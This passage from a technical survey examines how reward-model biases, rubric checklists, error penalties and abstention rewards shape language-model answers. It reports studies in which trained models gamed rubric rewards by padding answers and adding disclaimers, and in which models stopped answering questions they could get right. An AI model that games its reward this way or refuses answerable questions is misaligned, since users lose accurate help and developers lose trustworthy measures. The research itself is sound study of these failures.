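Reward models have improved since then. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model and four that were near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Across all the benchmark's answers, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones. These figures may overstate the bias, because they mix questions that need long answers with questions that don't. Among answers to the same prompt, in a separate set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10.

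Several of the newer reward models were instead biased against long answers in mathematics. Fein and colleagues gave each model wrong and correct solutions to school problems. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, and the correct ones were either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). An unbiased model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases. The older model favoured verbose solutions, but several newer ones chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove length bias, and may have overcorrected.

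A small correlation can still lead to much longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, without hidden reasoning, on prompts from real users, using the reward model with the lowest correlation (0.27) in the benchmark test above. Under ordinary GRPO, the average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user questions, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The algorithm may also have contributed, since the way a training loss averages over tokens can change answer length.

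The score on these questions rose from 77.2 to 90.6 as the answers grew longer. But a run with a correction for length scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the model could have improved as much without the extra text. The smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

### Checklists that reward content for being there

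Developers increasingly replace or supplement reward models with rubrics (the checklists described earlier), which can also favour length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that an answer satisfies by including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for specific statements carried about half of the total weight, those for lists of items 18%, style 11% and safety disclaimers 8%. Criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead.

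When Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with such checklists, its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding problems fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers also compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Longer answers satisfied more of the inclusion criteria (correlation 0.53), but length had no relationship with the criteria for avoiding problems. These results support the idea that the weighting encouraged length, but they don't prove it, because the researchers did not train a second model with different weights.

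The extra text contained claims as well as padding. Answers that satisfied more inclusion criteria made more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This resembles the toy model in which all claims are equally reliable. A penalty for each error would count against the longer answers, but a score based on the share of correct claims would not.

Three strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes, one reason is that most rubrics add up their criteria, so meeting easy ones can make up for a critical failure.

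Criteria that require a safety disclaimer are among the easy ones. The trained model satisfied 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%, the largest gain of any category. Training on a checklist can therefore teach a model to tell everybody to see a doctor by rewarding that sentence, even with no penalty for harm.

A lenient grader may also reward vagueness. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training accepted that an answer met a criterion and all three stronger judges disagreed. In 21% of them, the answer matched only the general topic of the criterion, and in 18% the grader had inferred a claim that the answer never made. Such a grader might accept "painkillers can affect blood pressure" as a warning about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. The weaker of their two graders made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one.

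### Lists, generalities and hedges

Reward models overvalue other features besides length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared human raters' choices on 100 pairs of answers per feature with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models used as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

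The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. So the popularity of lists partly reflects what readers want, at least when they compare two answers side by side.

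For vagueness, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of cases, because they preferred the vague version much more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, such as listing weight, mood, health and well-being as benefits of exercise without explaining how exercise affects any of them. They suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove false. If so, vagueness protects an answer from bad ratings, which a risk-averse objective would reward. However, they did not test this explanation, and their prompts for vagueness all concerned research on language processing, where readers expect specific answers.

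Openly admitting doubt, by contrast, lowers an answer's reward. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to factual, reasoning and mathematical questions. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Together, these results suggest that preference tuning favours confident generalities, which commit to little without sounding unsure, over both specific claims and honest uncertainty.

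Covering several viewpoints may be another way to avoid low ratings. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and the model can recommend renting, recommend buying, or present both sides. Half of the raters rank renting first, the balanced answer second and buying last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Ordinary preference learning implicitly applies the Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, so all three answers average 1 point.

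If the balanced answer is longer, any length bonus breaks the tie in its favour. Any penalty on the variance between raters does the same, because the balanced answer always earns 1 point and the others earn either 0 or 2. If 60% of raters prefer renting, that recommendation averages 1.2 points, and the balanced answer wins only with a length bonus above 0.2 points or a variance weight above about 0.21. Length bias and variance aversion can therefore lead to the same balanced answer, and readers cannot tell from the answer alone which one produced it.

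### Correcting for length

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each token, but this rewards brevity even if the answer is bad. Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 0.9 and is twice the average length for its group, while a poor one gets 0.1 and is half the average length. Subtracting 0.6 times the relative length gives −0.3 for the good answer and −0.2 for the poor one, so the poor answer ranks higher. Li, Lou and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty reduced task performance at every strength they tried. Singhal and colleagues found that penalising length often prevented the reward from rising at all.

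Li, Lou and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length:

R · 1/(1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α here sets the strength of the correction rather than a risk level. They used α = 0.33, which turns the two rewards above into 0.54 and 0.09 and keeps the good answer well ahead. An answer that earns nothing also gains nothing by being short. In the chat experiments, answers first grew longer and then became shorter once quality had stabilised. With α = 1, they became much shorter, but the model improved little on its starting point.

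Another approach is to correct the preference data. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length. The policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start, and judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same procedure failed on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

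Developers can also change the reward model itself. In Li, Cheng and colleagues' method, a second network predicts a feature such as relative length from the reward model's internal activity, and training penalises the reward model more when the prediction is more accurate. Fein and colleagues instead correct a reward model that is already trained. They average its internal activity for verbose and for concise correct answers, and remove the difference between the two averages from its activity on new answers. For the older reward model, this reduced the correlation across the benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. When they derived the correction from general instructions, the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

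All these methods have to separate useful detail from the length it adds. A reward model that ignored length completely might undervalue thorough answers, and the newer models' bias against verbose solutions suggests that overcorrection happens.

### When the pressure moves to another bias

Removing one bias can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest.

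| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. The model's stated confidence became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already penalize. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the harm. In this experiment, the penalty would have left a developer who wanted to avoid serious errors worse off.

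A length penalty might also encourage models to agree with the user, since agreeing may take fewer words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the length penalty in their training experiment did not clearly increase such agreement.

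The correction that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also had mixed effects. They trained reward models on additional pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to contain one of the unwanted features. The reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but their disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement. These increases seem to be overcorrections, since the reward models had not overvalued either feature before this training.

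Tests of the reward model alone may not reveal such problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias. In their proof, the same correction has different outcomes depending on which model the developer fine-tunes, even though every score on the test set is identical.

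Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method that estimates how reward depends on length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. It reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The researchers reviewed 30 corrections and concluded that none of the original publications contains enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward and then measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user.

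### Variety of text and variance of reward

Preference tuning should also make a model's answers to the same question more alike, because it scales each answer's probability in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose a starting model gives four answers equal probability, and their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best answer's probability rises from 25% to 64%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 86%. The variance of the reward falls from 1.25 to 0.62 with β = 1, and to 0.18 with β = 0.5.

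The preference-tuning objective is risk-neutral apart from the KL penalty, though its effect can look like variance aversion. The variance in reward falls because the model writes the best answer more often, which also raises the average reward.

Risk-neutral and variance-averse objectives differ when a single answer can earn different rewards. Suppose one answer earns 9 from half of the raters and 3 from the rest, while another always earns 5.5. The first has the higher average, 6, so a risk-neutral policy with a weak KL penalty will write it almost every time. The policy's text then varies very little, but its reward has a variance of 9. A mean-variance objective with λ above about 0.06 would favour the second answer. If ten quite different answers all earn 8, the reward has no variance, so a variance penalty does not favour any of them over the others.

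The KL penalty preserves variety among equally good answers, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. A biased reward can remove this variety by giving different rewards to answers that readers would value equally. If format alone explained why raters chose lists 65.5% of the time, a reward model would learn to give lists a 0.64-point bonus. With β = 0.2, that bonus would raise a model's use of lists from 30% of its answers to 91%. Uniform formatting is therefore not evidence of risk aversion, since a modest preference among raters is enough to produce it.

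### Adding a variance penalty to a length-biased reward

Length bias can change which answer is safest. In the earlier toy model, a one-line reply and a page of generalities scored the same, but a length bonus breaks the tie in favor of the page. Suppose an answer has room for 20 sentences, each earning a bonus of 0.1 points. Each sentence is either a generality or one of the toy model's claims, with an error penalty of 4 points. If errors are independent, each claim adds 0.6 − 2.25λ to the mean-variance score, and each generality adds 0.1.

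Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 changes the best answer from 20 claims to 20 generalities. Without the bonus, the best answer at λ = 0.25 would be empty. With it, the stronger variance penalty removes all the depth and commitment but leaves the length unchanged. CVaR can have the same effect, because each generality is guaranteed to add 0.1 points to the score, whatever else the answer contains.

In the ibuprofen example, the referral to a pharmacist always earned 5, and the detailed answers averaged 6 with a variance of 14.8. Suppose that a page of generalities would always earn 4.5 without length bias, and that the bias adds 1 point to any long answer.

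| Answer | Score at λ = 0.2, no length bias | Score at λ = 0.2, with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Referral in one sentence | 5 | 5 |
| Page of generalities | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Detailed answers | 3.04 | 4.04 |

The variance penalty rules out the detailed answers in both cases, but the length bias determines whether a short or a long answer replaces them. In this example, any bonus above half a point makes the page the safest choice.

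A variance penalty can also act on differences in length. If 100 extra tokens raise the reward by 0.2 points and lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, these differences add only 0.01 to the variance of the reward. A policy can remove that variance by making all its answers the same length, and making them all long also raises the average reward. The penalty should therefore make lengths more uniform before it makes answers shorter.

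The result would be different with a reward model that scores verbose answers lower, as some newer ones in mathematics do. The safest answer would then probably be short, and it might also be specific, since a model that reliably solves a problem takes little risk by stating the solution. None of these studies combined a variance penalty with a reward of known length bias. A useful experiment would apply the same penalty to a reward before and after a length correction, and count specific claims as well as tokens. If the calculations here are right, the penalty would reduce the number of doubtful claims in both cases but shorten answers mainly after the correction.

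## Penalties for false statements and the loss of detail

A developer can penalise errors without a risk measure by checking an answer's claims and lowering the reward when some are false. A model can then learn to be right more often, but it can also learn to leave claims out of a long answer or reply "I don't know" to a short question.

### Rewarding the share of correct claims

The simplest such reward for a long answer is its precision, the share of its claims that are correct. Precision doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so one correct fact about a person scores as high as fifty correct facts, although a model is far less likely to get all fifty right. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be correct than the average claim already in the answer. Since the claims that fill out a longer answer tend to be less reliable, this reward favours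 stopping early.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report that the first stage of their training reduced detail in this way. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 3,000 factual questions and checked the answers with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and looks for support in web search results. They then fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each question. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

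Choosing the best of ten answers probably contributed to the loss of detail. If each claim is 90% reliable, an answer with three claims has a 73% chance of perfect precision, and one with fifty claims has a 0.5% chance. Short answers therefore often score highest even when they are no more reliable on average, because their precision varies more. An objective that penalised variance in precision would instead favour longer answers, as in the claim-counting model.

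For the second stage, Chen and colleagues used GRPO with a reward that has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · J.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have support. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b determine how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

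| Reward in the second stage | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
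| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, which seems to contradict their warning that rewarding only factuality can teach a model to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

Part of the explanation is the 1 in the denominator, which they added to avoid dividing by zero. At 90% precision, F/(T + 1) is 0.45 for an answer with one claim, 0.82 for ten claims and 0.88 for fifty. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct exceeds the current reward. After one correct claim, that threshold is 50%, whereas under plain precision any claim that was less than certain would lower the expected reward. For an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50, the two thresholds are 88% and 90%, so the difference hardly matters. The extra 1 stops answers from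 shrinking to a few safe facts, but it cannot explain why answers that already contained dozens of claims gained more correct ones.

The total number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, as the model made 12 fewer unsupported claims and 6.5 more supported ones. The answers still became more detailed by the paper's measure, which counts only supported claims.

### Generalities that raise precision

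Some of the new supported claims were irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Such filler raises precision because general facts are easy to get right. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril makes ten specific claims, nine of them correct, and scores 9/11, or 0.82. If the model adds forty textbook statements about painkillers, each 99% reliable, the expected reward rises to 0.95. Plain precision, which leaves out the extra 1 in the denominator, would also rise, from 90% to 97%. A variance penalty would not discourage filler, because filler is almost always correct. Once very short answers no longer score well, adding generalities is the easiest way to exploit the reward.

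This explains why adding the detail term improved both precision and the count of supported claims but made the answers worse. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred them to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. A judge's bias towards long answers cannot explain this, since the more detailed answers lost more often. The relevance term solved most of the problem. With precision and relevance rewarded together, the model made 23% more supported claims than the original and half as many unsupported ones, and it won 54.4% of comparisons. A penalty for errors therefore need not reduce detail if the reward also makes the answer address the question.

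A reward without the extra 1 can still reduce coverage. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with two rewards. The truthfulness reward averages a separate model's estimates of whether each claim is true. The other reward compares the answer with a checklist of facts. To build the checklist, they sampled eight answers from the model before this training and kept important claims that Wikipedia supported, so the checklist contains only facts the model could already state. In the table, recall rises with the number of supported claims and reaches 1 at 32 claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, two sets of questions that call for long answers.

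| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall | Preferred to untrained model on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.614 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.633 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.776 | 94.6% |

On LongWiki, the truthfulness reward nearly halved recall. Adding the checklist restored recall, and precision stayed well above the untrained model's. All the trained models were trained with a mild penalty for excessive length, so the difference between them comes from the factual rewards.

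Coverage did not fall on every dataset. Under the truthfulness reward, recall rose slightly on LongFact and hardly changed on a third set, Factory. The untrained model's precision was even lower on Factory than on LongWiki, so hard questions alone do not explain the drop. But judges preferred the truthfulness-only model's answers on Factory just 15.3% of the time, so a stable number of correct claims did not mean the answers were still useful.

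The same trade-off appeared when Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning version of the model, rewarding the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.532 to 0.647, but recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. When they also rewarded the number of claims, recall rose to 0.616 and precision was 0.568.

### Five methods on the same test

Such methods are hard to compare because their developers use different models, questions and graders. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of them and applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over 490 biography requests.

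| Method | What it rewards | Claims | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 |
| FLAME | Precision | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 |
| FactAlign | Precision and number of supported claims | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for refusing | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | Precision and relevance | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 |
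| FAITH | Correct short answers and suitable refusals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 |

No method substantially improved on the untrained model. The only statistically significant gains appeared after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. Chen and colleagues' method then gained slightly on a score that combines precision and recall, and FAITH, whose answers contained very little information, gained in precision.

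FAITH has the highest precision in the table and by far the least content. Its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3 during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate the brief reference answers of quiz datasets. Reinforcement learning left the average at 3 words, so the penalty for errors did not cause the drop, though a researcher who compared only the original and final models might well have blamed the reward.

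FLAME also lost detail during supervised fine-tuning, which cut its biographies from 27.6 claims to about 23. The later DPO stage, which trains on answers to factual questions ranked by precision, left the number at 23.5. FactAlign, which rewards the number of supported claims as well as precision, left the length of biographies almost unchanged. In a separate test of the model FactAlign's developers released, unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

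The result for Chen and colleagues' method is weaker evidence. Amatya and colleagues trained it for only 400 steps, 11% of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, so their experiment cannot show that the full method fails. They did confirm that its reward rises with the number of correct but irrelevant claims in an answer. However, this short training run did not produce an unusual number of such claims. They appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote at length.

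The claim checker, VeriScore, adds another bias because it treats a true claim as false if its web search finds no support. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A penalty based on this check therefore also applies to true but obscure details, and a model could avoid it by keeping to well-documented facts.

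### How confident a model has to be

With a short question, a model that wants to avoid an error has little to leave out, so it has to answer or abstain. The earlier rule for rewards of 1 and −1 extends to any reward r for a right answer, w for a wrong one and s for "I don't know". A risk-neutral model with a chance p of being right should answer when

p · r + (1 − p) · w > s, or p > (s − w)/(r − w).

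KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering yields 3p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only if p is more than two-thirds. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards gives 1, −2 and 0 and leaves the threshold unchanged. Rewarding abstention this way is therefore equivalent to giving nothing for abstaining and making the penalty for an error twice the reward for a right answer.

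A variance penalty again raises the threshold. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 3 points, so an attempt has a variance of 9p(1 − p), and the model should answer when

3p − 1 − 9λ · p(1 − p) > 1.

The threshold rises from 67% at λ = 0 to 73% at λ = 0.1, 79% at 0.25 and 85% at 0.5. CVaR at a risk level of 5% sets a much higher threshold of 98.3%, because an attempt scores more than the certain 1 point only if its chance of being wrong is below a third of 5%. Both calculations pool the rewards for all the questions on which the model is equally unsure, since a model that always gives the same answer to a question has no variance in its reward for that question.

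Most benchmarks create the opposite incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. Those nine also give no credit for leaving out a dubious detail, asking for clarification or answering "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism in *Nature*.

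They propose stating a threshold t in the question's instructions and penalising errors by t/(1 − t) points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which does not match its formula.) If the instructions omit the threshold, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Including it allows one model to adapt and do best under all of them. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and developers can test for it by checking whether a model answers fewer questions, and makes fewer errors, as t rises.

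### Models that stop answering questions they could answer

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-14B. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which sets the same threshold. They trained the model at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it on trivia questions at 65% and 85%. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds.

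| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | No answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest reward | 22 | 6 | 72 | 0.009 |
| Reinforcement learning, most answers | 32 | 14 | 54 | −0.027 |
| Original model with a confidence filter | 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.024 |
| Original model with a trained answer selector | 26 | 4 | 69 | 0.042 |

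Reinforcement learning prevented most of the errors but also lost a large share of the right answers. The resulting model scored about 0 on the reward it was trained on, which is what a model would score by never answering. High thresholds justify a lot of abstention, so the number of unanswered questions alone is not a sign of failure. The selector method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a copy to judge whether an answer is correct. It kept more right answers than the best reinforcement-learning run and let through fewer wrong ones, so some of the loss was unnecessary.

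The threshold also had little effect on how often the trained models answered. When it rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions they answered fell by only about two percentage points in the two versions for which Terven and colleagues give a figure. With the selector, the share fell from about 41% to 21%. The trained models had mostly learned to abstain more in general, which falls short of behavioural calibration. On a second set of questions, however, the selector still scored slightly below never answering.

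Some penalties were undeserved because the grader counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed wording. The researchers reviewed 62 answers that it had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They did not choose these answers at random, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole test. Still, a model trained with such a grader loses points for correct answers in unexpected words, which makes abstaining look better than it is.

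Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model abstain even on questions it would usually get right. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Answering averages 0.75 points on an easy question and −3.5 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy ones and averages 0.375. But answering everything averages −1.375, so training at first makes the model less likely to answer any question. If the model does not learn to tell easy questions from hard ones quickly enough, it stops answering both. It then rarely tries an easy question, so it has few chances to learn that answering one raises its score.

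The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this pull weakens by the same factor as the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 easy questions unseen in training. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. A policy that answered the easy questions would have scored higher, so the optimiser had failed. A seven-billion-parameter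 model also stopped answering within ten steps, but after more than 6,000 steps it began to answer many of the easy questions again.

The researchers designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing. Ordinary training may be less prone to such a sudden collapse. But *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, most of the groups of sampled answers that taught the model about abstaining contained only errors and abstentions. Abstaining got the highest reward in these groups, so the model learned to abstain before it could become more accurate.

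How often a model trained with KnowRL refuses to answer depends heavily on the training settings. When Amatya and colleagues followed the procedure in the KnowRL paper, the model refused about 0.2% of questions. When they used the settings in the released code, which include a learning rate ten times higher, it refused at least 98%. It also refused 97% when they used the paper's settings but skipped the initial supervised stage. In their first four runs, all of which ended in near-total refusal, the average output shrank from 344 tokens to 89.

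The stable run may not have found the best policy for its reward. It finished with an average reward of about −0.64, including points for format and for facts in the reasoning. A model that always refused would score at least zero, because it would get 1 point for each refusal and lose at most 1 for bad formatting. In this sense, the runs that collapsed were better optimised than the stable one. For answering to score higher than refusing under this reward, a developer would need a more accurate model or less credit for refusals.

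Accuracy measured only on the questions a model answers can rise even as the model gets fewer questions right. When Amatya and colleagues tested the model released by KnowRL's developers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy by this measure had risen from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, its refusals had risen from 10% to 93% of the questions, and its correct answers had fallen from nine to two out of 500.

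### Stating confidence instead of abstaining

A model does not have to choose between a bare answer and silence. It can give its best answer and say how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

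Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.2 on average. If it gives 60%, it averages 0.36, the highest possible value. Stating the true probability p scores p² on average, which is never negative and grows with p, so the model should always give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.01 if the model states 10%, so the rule penalizes misplaced confidence without giving the model a reason to withhold the answer.

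Without the correctness term, a model could gain by giving answers it knows to be false. The Brier score alone averages −0.21 for an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence, but it gives 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of zero. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because with equal weights the incentive to improve almost disappears on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. Damani and colleagues show that some other confidence scores reward false answers even when the correctness term is included. With a logarithmic score, the honest answer at 30% averages −0.31, while the certain error with zero confidence still gets 0.

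A variance penalty has an unusual effect on this reward. The rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 2q, so the model can reduce the variance by stating a lower confidence. The best value is

q = p/(1 + 4λ · p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.6, a risk-neutral model states 60%, a model with λ = 0.25 states 48%, and one with λ = 0.5 states 41%. Even at λ = 0.5, the answer scores above zero, so variance aversion makes the model understate its confidence rather than abstain. Under CVaR at 5%, a model with more than a 5% chance of being wrong should state a confidence of zero. Both objectives preserve the answer's detail but cause excessive hedging.

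Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give correct answers and accurate confidence estimates on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% of a model trained only on correctness, but the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the other model. The improvement is large, but a 21-point gap could still seriously mislead users about how far to trust an answer.

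Che and colleagues compared this approach directly with training that lets the model abstain. They made the model answer every question, trained an estimate of its confidence, and applied the threshold afterwards. On the same mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, the share of questions it answered with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. With the larger model, these figures reached 98% and 94% in a single run. Because they calculated confidence from the model's internal activity, the experiment does not show that a model can learn to express its confidence equally well in words.

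These experiments used short answers, each with a single confidence score. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the idea to long answers by training a model to attach a confidence score to each statement. The reward favours low scores for false statements rather than penalising the statements themselves. In a detailed answer about ibuprofen, the model could then give a high score to the statement that the drug can raise blood pressure and a lower score to one about the risk of a single dose. In medical or legal uses, a developer could hide statements that score below a threshold, which would shorten the answers again. But the hidden detail would still be generated, and the developer could change the threshold without retraining the model.

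## Penalties for harm, refusals and cautious wording

A correct answer can still do harm, for example by helping someone commit a crime. A model can nearly always avoid this by refusing, so the effect of a harm penalty on the length and commitment of answers depends largely on the reward for refusing.

### What a refusal earns

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into modern cars. The model could explain the methods step by step, give a general overview with advice on protecting a car, or refuse. For illustration, let these replies earn 8, 4 and 0 points for helpfulness and have harm scores of 2, −1 and −2, where any score above zero means harmful. If the developer subtracts ν times the harm score from helpfulness, the totals are:

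| Reply | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step methods | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| General overview | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Refusal | 2 | 4 | 10 |

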